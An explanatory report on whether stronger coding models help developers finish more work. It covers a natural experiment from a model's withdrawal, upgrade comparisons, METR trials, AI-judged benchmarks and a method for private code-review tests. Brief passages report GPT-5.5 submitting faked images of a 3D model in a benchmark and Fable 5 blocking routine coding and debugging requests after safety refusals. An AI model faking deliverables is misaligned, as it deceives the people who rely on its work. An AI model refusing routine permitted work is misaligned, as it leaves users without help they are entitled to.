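Anthropic, which makes the Fable models, says testers found Fable 5.2 clearer than earlier versions. In the statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in his review, the company doesn't explain how the testers judged clarity. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it promised shorter updates and closer attention to writing instructions. Parrott and Shipper agreed that the explanations were easier to follow, but the model still routinely went over the word counts they gave it.

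## Do developers finish more work when they use a higher-scoring model?

If a higher-scoring model helps developers finish more work, the gain seems too small to show up clearly in the number of changes they merge. When users of Claude Fable 5 suddenly lost access to it in June 2026, they kept merging about the same share of their pull requests. People produce a lot more code when they start using an agent, but studies of that change can't show what a better model would add for a team that already has agents.

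### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export control directive forced the company to withdraw it from every customer, and access returned on 1 July. Hua (2026) uses the withdrawal as a natural experiment in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. A model's effect is usually hard to separate from its users' skill and choice of tasks, because early adopters may be better developers and may save the new model for their hardest jobs. Here, the same people had the model, lost it and got it back for reasons unrelated to their work.

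Most of them fell back on Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. Accounting only for chance in a sample of 731 tasks, Fable 5's true lead could be anywhere from 6.4 to 15.2 points.

Claude Code can add a line to a pull request naming the model that helped write it. Hua searched public GitHub projects for these lines and found 297 developers whose pull requests listed Fable 5 during its first three days. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers whose pull requests listed Opus 4.8 between 26 May and 15 July and never listed Fable 5. Hua counted a pull request as merged if someone merged it within seven days.

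Hua used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that Fable users merge 90% of their pull requests during the withdrawal and 93% when they have the model, while Opus users go from 91% to 92% over the same dates. One point of the Fable users' rise would probably have happened anyway, so the method credits Fable with the other two. Hua's version also adjusts for each developer's usual merge rate and for each calendar day. It estimates one difference for the three days before the withdrawal (β₁) and another for the two weeks after access returned (β₃), both relative to the withdrawal, and averages them:

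effect of access = (β₁ + β₃) ÷ 2

By this measure, access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

This assumes that the two groups' merge rates would have moved in parallel if Anthropic had not withdrawn Fable. As a check, Hua compared the withdrawal with the two weeks before Fable's release, when nobody had it either. The result should be close to zero. It was −2.6 points (interval −6.2 to +1.1), which is consistent with zero but larger than the effect Hua found for Fable.

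Developers with access to Fable used it for only some of their work. It appeared in 82.3% of the group's Claude pull requests in the first three days and 26.9% after it came back, when subscribers could use at most half of their weekly limit on it until 7 July. The average of these two shares is 54 points higher than the share during the withdrawal. Dividing the effect of access by 0.54 gives the effect on a pull request that used Fable, which Hua estimates at 2.7 points (−2.6 to +8.0).

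### How large an effect could the study have missed?

These developers merged almost all their pull requests within a week, with or without Fable. The rate was 91.8% during the withdrawal, so even a perfect model could have raised it by only about 8 points. A rise of 4.3 points, the top of Hua's interval, would mean that Fable helped developers merge roughly half of the pull requests they would otherwise not have merged within a week. The interval therefore covers a good part of the possible improvement, even though it looks narrow.

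The main estimate also gives every pull request equal weight, so it mostly reflects the most prolific developers. One person seems to have written more than a quarter of the Fable group's Claude pull requests in the final two weeks. The estimate rose to 3.6 points (−1.1 to +8.3) when Hua counted at most 20 pull requests per developer, and to 3.7 (−5.5 to +12.9) when each developer had equal weight. Hua writes that access raised the merge rate by at most 4.3 points, but that limit applies to the average pull request, and a typical developer may have gained more.

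A shortage of reviewers can't explain the result, because hardly anyone was reviewing. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the pull request's author merged it in 95% of cases, and 90% had no approval from another account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. A merge therefore shows only that the author was satisfied. METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the tests, but almost nobody in Hua's data made that kind of judgement. If Fable's code was easier for a colleague to accept, this study would largely have missed it, as Hua acknowledges.

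Developers may also have attempted harder work with the stronger model. The design partly addresses this by comparing all of a person's Claude pull requests in each period, however they divided the work between models, but it can't rule out that people took on more ambitious jobs while they had Fable. Hua found no clear difference between developers' Fable pull requests and their other ones in the length of their descriptions, the number of files they mentioned or the share that added features, though these are crude signs of difficulty. The Fable pull requests changed about 16% more lines, with an interval from −9% to +48%, so they could have been considerably larger.

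In a count of merges, a corrected typo counts the same as a new payment system. Epoch AI instead had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged change in OpenAI's Codex repository. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that, by these estimates, would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. Better models may be one reason, but better harnesses or more practice with agents may also have contributed.

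The two models may also have been too similar in everyday use. Fable led Opus by only 1.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, largely because one in five Fable runs fell back to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal. If this also happened in ordinary work, Opus did some of the work credited to Fable. Immersive Labs, which sells cybersecurity training, complains in *Fable 5 is back* that the restored version blocked more routine coding and debugging requests. Developers also had little time to learn what the new model was good for, only three days followed by two weeks.

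Hua's explanation is that Fable can solve harder problems, but developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. In an Anthropic survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, more than half said they could fully hand off at most 20% of their work. The very high merge rates fit this explanation, although the study doesn't test it. If it's right, a better model could matter more as developers give agents harder work.

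### Five upgrades, no rise in merges

Hua also looked at what happened when developers moved to a new version of Claude. This analysis compares each person's pull requests in the week before a release, made with the old model, with those in the week after, made with the new one. Of eight upgrades between February and September 2026, Hua pooled five for the main estimate:

| Upgrade | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro (points) | Developers who switched | Change in merge rate, points (95% interval) |
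|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 | 115 | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 | 113 | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 | 404 | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 | 458 | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 | 118 | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |
| Pooled | | 1,208 | −0.9 (−1.9 to +0.2) |

None of the upgrades clearly raised or lowered the merge rate. The upgrades are weaker evidence than the withdrawal in one way, because developers chose when to switch, but there are many more of them. The timing may also have affected some results. For example, a fault in Claude Code lowered its quality just after the release of Opus 4.7. Developers who didn't switch also merged slightly less after the releases, and subtracting their change from that of developers who switched gives −1.1 points (−3.1 to +0.9).

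The upgrades have the same ceiling problem as the withdrawal, since about 84% of the developers had merged all their pull requests the week before. Hua therefore checked measures with more room to improve. The share of pull requests merged within an hour, which started at about 77%, didn't change. The share that failed one of GitHub's automatic checks, such as tests and builds, showed no clear change (+0.3 points, −1.4 to +2.0).

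The failed checks are probably better evidence than the merges because they don't depend on the author's opinion. About 19% of the pull requests with checks had a failure, so the largest fall the interval allows, 1.4 points, would remove only about one failure in 14. If the new models broke things far less often, some of that improvement should have appeared in the checks.

The closest measure of finished work is the number of pull requests merged per week. Developers who switched to a higher-scoring model merged 2.4% more than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. A 10% gain could easily justify the price of upgrading, so the data don't rule out that upgrading is worthwhile.

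Other studies have found gains from better models. Hua cites one in which contributions to open-source Python packages rose after GitHub upgraded Copilot's model in June 2022, and another in which each year of model progress cut the time people took on assigned tasks by about 8%. The programmers in RealHumanEval were also generally faster with higher-scoring models. A better model may save time without changing whether the work gets merged, and Hua did not measure the hours people spent.

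Merge rates are even less reliable when different people use each model. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, developers merged 91.7% of the pull requests that named Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those that named Fable 5, so ranking by merge rate would put Opus 4.8, the weaker model, first. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap shrank from 2.6 points to 0.9 and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the original gap came from differences in which developers used each model and in which projects.

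### METR's trials of AI against no AI

Hua does not estimate how much people gain by adopting an agent in the first place. The best-known experiment on whether using AI helps at all is METR's trial from the first half of 2025, in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The result is now out of date because the tools were much weaker than today's, and the trial did not compare models.

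METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant, and METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger.

Developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment was therefore losing the tasks on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this problem worse. It is also hard to measure how long a task took if the developer was doing something else while an agent worked on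 it.

METR decided to change the study's design. Its options include running shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none, but that might discourage even more of the developers who rely on AI from taking part.

Other methods give much larger estimates, which need at least as much caution. In another study from February 2026, METR had a model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The staff appeared to finish these tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast, but the researcher calls this a soft upper bound on the true gain. Respondents to a survey METR published in May estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any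 group, possibly because they knew how badly people had judged this in the past.

Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Starting from that report, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Even if he is right, his estimate combines the effect of having agents with several years of improvements in models and harnesses.

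### When the extra code reaches a reviewer

In early 2026, Microsoft let its engineers use Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that run from the command line. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva studied the results in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026). Engineers who adopted the agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written summary. Microsoft's engineers already had other forms of Copilot, so the increase is the effect of adding a command-line agent to existing AI tools.

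That is ten times Hua's estimate for a model upgrade and more than twice the upper end of its interval. The ratio isn't precise because the two studies cover very different people, and many of those in Hua's study worked alone on their own projects. But it suggests that a team with no agents has more to gain from adopting one than a team with agents has from its next model upgrade.

More merged code doesn't always mean more finished work. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The records covered about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare those that had just started using it with those that hadn't yet. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, saved changes (commits) by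 20% and pull requests by 23%. Earlier AI assistants, which mainly suggested code as people typed, had much smaller effects.

But the firms didn't resolve significantly more issues in Jira, a task-tracking system where an issue counts as resolved once the work is in use. The estimate was slightly positive, and the confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton found no sign that the issues had become bigger, which would have hidden a real gain.

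They attribute the gap to code review, which many engineers in the LeadDev survey also named as a bottleneck. After agents arrived, reviews took longer, involved more comments and more often led to revisions. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), also written by AI, puts the increases at 49% for review time and 35% for comments per pull request. The share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes rose from 13% to about 25%, although the pull requests were no larger.

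More frequent requests for changes could offset most of the gain from opening more pull requests. As a rough example, suppose a firm used to open 100 pull requests a month, and reviewers asked for changes on 13. With agents it opens 123, and reviewers ask for changes on 25% of them, or about 31. The number accepted without changes rises only from 87 to 92, or about 6%. The others may well be accepted later, but each one needs more work from its author and another review.

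Reviewers may also have become stricter. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton in an interview that the firm began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages. Only one person, a senior engineer, could approve changes on the project, and they looked at the junior engineer's work about once a week, so the delay came partly from the firm's policy. Jellyfish wrote of an earlier version of the study that code quality didn't seem to be suffering, which makes it less likely that worse code explains all the extra revisions.

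In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang also found that, among more than 100,000 GitHub developers, autocomplete and two generations of agents together raised commits by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. Those are still large gains, so human bottlenecks don't cancel all the benefit of faster coding.

These studies don't show how a better model would affect a firm whose reviewers are overloaded. If it only wrote code faster, the review queue would get longer. If reviewers had to send less of its code back, the firm might finish more work even with the same number of pull requests. METR's maintainers found such differences in code quality between models with similar test results. But Chen and Stratton compare firms before and after they adopted agents, and most of the developers Hua studied had no one reviewing their code.

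## How can a team measure which model is most useful for its own work?

A team can most directly find out which model suits its work by testing the candidates on pull requests it has already dealt with. However, few teams have enough past work to tell similarly capable models apart. Even with 120 known issues, a ten-point lead can be due to chance. Judges' comparisons of finished work, records of live use and users' votes can draw on larger samples, but they measure a model's usefulness to the team less directly.

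### Judges who compare finished work

Much professional work has no test suite, so some evaluators ask judges to compare finished work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, including software developers and audio technicians. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation ranked work by models and people without being told which was which, spending over an hour on each comparison.

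The researchers work at OpenAI, but a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, came first. The experts rated 47.6% of its work as at least as good as the human version. They particularly liked its formatting and slides, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy.

In GDPval, two experts agreed only about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so one senior engineer's preference between two reviews is weak evidence. GDPval reduced this noise by giving each model three attempts at every task and having three experts grade each attempt. Removing the models' names didn't fully hide their identities, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

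Experts are expensive, so Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, to grade the work. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but less often when it graded strong OpenAI models.

GDPval-AA, a version run by Artificial Analysis, uses only AI judges. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how it works. Each model attempts the 220 public tasks in the same harness. A judge then sees the task, its files and two models' submissions, labelled A and B at random, and picks the better one. The judge for each pair is GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5. The first matches spread each model across many tasks, judges and opponents, and later ones mostly pair models with similar ratings, because those results are the hardest to predict. Artificial Analysis then turns the results into ratings, much as Chatbot Arena does with votes.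 On the usual Elo scale,

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives Opus 5.5 a rating of 1866 and Fable 5.2 a rating of 1830. By this formula, judges would prefer Opus's work about 55% of the time. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points. If the errors are independent, the true gap could be anywhere from just below zero to about 73 points, so the lead that Mowshowitz noticed could be due to chance.

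An earlier version of GDPval-AA used a single Gemini model as its judge. gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Calls Out GDPval-AA Benchmark as Uninformative* reports that Mollick, a Wharton professor, wanted people to stop reporting the benchmark for that reason. Using three judges from different companies reduces the risk of bias towards one company's models, but all three may share the same weaknesses.

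In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 240 freelance projects, such as product designs and animations, together with the professionals' original work. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The researchers first tried grading with detailed checklists, but some work met every item and still fell short of professional standards.

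The reported rate of agreement between judges, more than 94%, is less impressive than it sounds because the best agent at the time succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Two judges who each approved 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 had reached 15.8% and Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3% by July 2026. The Center also tried AI judges. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, the judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Opus 4.8 about 2.5 times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model. AI judges may therefore be good enough to choose between two AI models, but not to decide whether either one's work is acceptable.

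AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from four simulated business projects. It grades each submission with pass-or-fail checks and also compares its analysis and presentation with another model's. A well-presented report with the wrong conclusion can therefore fail checks. But the AI judges that apply the checks don't see the source files, so they could accept a convincing citation of something the files don't contain. In a separate legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis gives a task zero if the work contains a serious fabrication. A team comparing code reviews could use a similar rule for comments about code that doesn't exist.

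In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect models to become more useful in practice as they improve on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, but note that the benchmarks' tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. GDPval puts all the context in the prompt, whereas JetBrains' users opened their sessions with an average of 31 words. The Remote Labor Index leaves out back-end programming because it is hard to assess on the judges' web platform.

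### What developers do with the comments

A team can gather evidence about a review tool from its daily use, without setting up a test. The online track of Martian's *Code Review Bench* collects recent public pull requests that an AI reviewer has commented on. A model lists the reviewer's suggestions and the fixes the developer made in later commits, then matches the two lists.

Suppose the reviewer makes ten suggestions and the developer then fixes eight things, five of which the reviewer had suggested. Precision is 5 out of 10 (50%), and recall is 5 out of 8 (62.5%). The pull requests are new, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

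CodeRabbit reported 49.2% precision and 53.5% recall on about 300,000 pull requests from January and February 2026, which put it first on F1. A few days earlier, Eisenkot (2026) had announced in *Baz #1 in Precision in independent Code Review Bench* that his own company's tool was first on precision. Both claims can be true because each vendor chose the measure it led on.

CodeRabbit's sample is so large that luck hardly affects its figures, but they can still be biased. Qodo, a competitor, points out that developers sometimes ignore correct comments and accept convenient suggestions that fix no defect. The recall figure also covers only problems that someone fixed after the review, so a bug that nobody noticed doesn't lower it. Each tool also reviews different projects for different people, the same problem that made Opus 4.8 look better than Fable 5 in Hua's merge rates.

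A precision of 49.2% doesn't mean that half the comments were wrong. Atlassian, which sells an AI reviewer, found that its engineers resolved about 45% of comments from human colleagues and 40% to 45% of comments from its AI. The AI reached that level after Atlassian added a second model to filter its comments. A filter can also raise the resolution rate by removing correct but inconvenient comments, so a team should track how many comments get through. Atlassian says its coverage stayed about the same.

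A team can remove the largest bias by randomly assigning each new pull request to one of two models, but collecting enough data takes time. If developers act on 50% of one model's comments and 45% of the other's, the team needs about 1,600 comments from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It needs more if developers tend to act on or ignore comments on the same pull request together. This comparison also won't reveal problems that both models missed.

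### Asking users to vote

Voting is quicker. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users vote for one of two answers from unnamed models. According to Contrary Research, the site shows the models' names only after the vote and ignores any vote cast once the names are visible.

A team could show the developer who opened a pull request two reviews from different models, in random order, and ask which she would rather have received. If one model wins 60 of 100 votes, the true rate at which developers prefer it is probably between 50% and 69%. The team would need nearly 400 votes to distinguish a 55% preference from an even split. Several votes from one person provide less evidence than the same number from different people.

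Collecting more votes doesn't help if voters judge the wrong thing. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, people were barely better than chance at picking the plan that would help them more. Style control can adjust for length and formatting, but not for a claim that nobody checked. A programmer who doesn't know that her code for discounts breaks refunds may prefer the shorter, friendlier review that doesn't mention refunds. Votes are therefore a better measure of which comments people like reading than of which model finds more defects.

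### A private test of code review

To measure missed defects, a team needs pull requests whose problems it already knows. Such a test could go as follows:

1. Decide in advance what result would change the team's choice. Qodo also recommends agreeing on the criteria before any tool runs, because it is easy to find a reason afterwards to prefer the model one already liked.
2. Draw past pull requests at random from the last few months, including small and dull ones, and restore each to the version that its first reviewer saw. Include some with no known problems.
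3. Build the answer key from several sources: human review comments, bugs that someone fixed later, a few bugs that engineers plant, and findings from the candidate models that an engineer has confirmed. Also score the models without the issues that only one of them supplied.
4. Give every model the same harness, instructions and limits on time and money. The Remote Labor Index allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project and the other models $50, which is defensible given their prices but makes the scores harder to compare.
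5. Run each model at least three times on every pull request. Extra runs show how consistent a model is, but they don't add new issues to the test.
6. Remove the models' names, shuffle the reviews, and copy each comment into a standard form with the file, the line and the claim. The person who decides whether a comment is right then has fewer clues to which model wrote it.
7. Give each issue a weight for severity before seeing the results, and count false alarms separately, including those on the sound pull requests.
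8. Record what each review cost and how long it took. Then give other engineers the original comments and time how long they need to accept or dismiss each one, since the standard form hides differences in wording.

A team's past review comments alone would make a poor answer key for testing models. Cate had AI agents turn 4,176 old review comments into 57 checks and apply them to about 500 merged pull requests. The agents found around 700 problems, 71% of which neither people nor review bots had raised. In 65 cases, a reviewer had flagged a problem on one pull request but let the same kind of problem through on another.

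But a key can also include too many minor problems. Cate traced 345 of the missed problems and found that later fixes had touched the same lines in only 20 cases, compared with about 17 expected for similar code. The follow-up lasted 42 days at most and covered only bugs, so it would not have caught slower damage to the design. Still, many valid complaints may matter little, which is a good reason to weight issues by severity.

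### What 120 issues can show

Suppose a team runs this test with 120 known issues and counts an issue as found if a model raises it in at least two of three runs. Model A finds 66 and Model B finds 54:

| | B found it | B missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A found it | 36 | 30 | 66 |
| A missed it | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| Total | 54 | 66 | 120 |

Model A's recall is 55% and Model B's is 45%, a difference of 10 points. Only the 48 issues that exactly one model found help to separate them. If b is the number that only A found, c the number that only B found and n the total, the standard error of the difference is

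√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n = √(48 − 1.2) ÷ 120 = 0.057

or 5.7 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about −1 to 21. This is a paired interval, because both models reviewed the same code. If each had reviewed its own set of 120 issues, the interval would have been slightly wider, from −3 to 23.

The test therefore doesn't settle the choice, because Model A may find far more issues or the two may be equally good. With about 150 issues and the same measured rates, the interval would exclude zero. But if A's true lead is 10 points, a test of that size will detect it only about half the time, because luck will often make the measured lead smaller. For an 80% chance, the team needs about 310 issues.

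Even that assumes every issue is a separate piece of evidence. Issues in the same pull request usually aren't. A model that opens the right file may find all three problems in a change, while one that misunderstands the change may miss all three. Let m be the number of issues per pull request, and ρ the correlation between the models' differences on two issues in the same one. The number of issues needed grows by a factor of roughly

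1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With three issues per pull request and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.4. The 150 issues become 210, from 70 pull requests. The table shows how this affects the margin of error when the models' rates are the same as in the example:

| Issues in the test | Margin if issues are independent | Margin with three per pull request |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±27 points | ±32 points |
| 50 | ±17 points | ±20 points |
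| 120 | ±11 points | ±13 points |
| 300 | ±7 points | ±8 points |

The 0.2 is invented, but a team doesn't have to guess this value. A short program can draw whole pull requests at random from the test, allowing repeats, until it has as many pull requests as the original test, and then recalculate the difference. It repeats both steps a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is an interval that accounts for issues sharing a pull request.

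Severity weights can widen the interval further, because a few serious issues then account for most of the score. If only ten of the 120 issues are critical, and A finds seven while B finds six, the team has learned almost nothing about which model is better at finding critical issues.

An inconclusive test can still help a team choose a model. Suppose A also raised 54 false alarms and B raised 18, and an engineer needs three minutes to dismiss each one. A's 36 extra false alarms would take 108 minutes to dismiss, or nine minutes for each of the 12 extra issues it found. Most teams would spend nine minutes to catch a payment bug, but perhaps not to correct a vague variable name. The 12-issue lead is uncertain, though, and if A's true advantage is only three issues, each one takes 36 minutes.

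### Following the developer's advice instead

Model developers also tell customers which model to use. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most tasks and Fable 5.2 for the hardest projects. This advice is free and comes from people who have used the models more than almost any customer has. But Anthropic is advising many kinds of customers, has no reason to recommend a competitor's model, and earns more when customers choose an expensive one.

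A developer's advice can also leave out a good option. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* puts the smaller Sonnet 5.5 first with 1811, ahead of Opus 5.5 with 1796 and Fable 5.2 with 1781. This is a reason to include Sonnet in the team's test, but not to replace Opus everywhere, because their intervals overlap and business documents aren't code reviews. A developer's guide is most useful for choosing candidates and settings, and the team can then check the recommendation on its own pull requests.

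When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a general prompt to check its work and the layout of its files, experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. A gain of that size could easily reverse a close comparison, so a team should test prompting advice and give each model a reasonable chance to perform well before it settles on the instructions.

### Small, private and soon out of date

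The most serious objection to private tests is their small size. A team that merges ten pull requests a week may need months to collect 300 issues worth finding. It can plant bugs to speed this up, but the test then partly measures how well models find the kinds of bugs its engineers think to plant.

Nobody outside the team can check the results. OpenAI's audits found broken tasks in public benchmarks that thousands of people had used, and a private answer key probably has mistakes too. The engineer who writes it may favour a particular model without realising it. A colleague can rescore a sample of comments without seeing the first scores, which would catch some of these errors but not a poor choice of pull requests.

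New models come out so often that a test that takes two months may compare models that nobody plans to use by the time it ends. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. A team can reuse its answer key for each new model, though, and rerunning the test takes much less work than building the key. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) published results for Fable 5.1 on 21 tasks for the web framework Rails the day after the model came out. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, the same as Opus 5, but was faster and cost less. Code review takes longer to retest because someone has to check any new comments that aren't in the key.

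If a team keeps adjusting its prompt until a model does well on the same 40 pull requests, the score will overstate how well that model reviews new ones. The team should keep some pull requests aside for the final comparison and regularly add recent ones to the test.

A public score is the better guide when a team's private test would be very small. With 20 issues, a team could miss a difference of 25 points that a public benchmark with hundreds of tasks might show clearly. A public score is also the better guide for a new team with no past work, or for one choosing between models of very different strength. Public scores are more trustworthy when the work closely resembles the benchmark, such as fixing well-described bugs in a project with good tests. In the SWE-TaskFlow experiment, the ordinary score was still a fairly accurate guide when the requirements arrived in stages.
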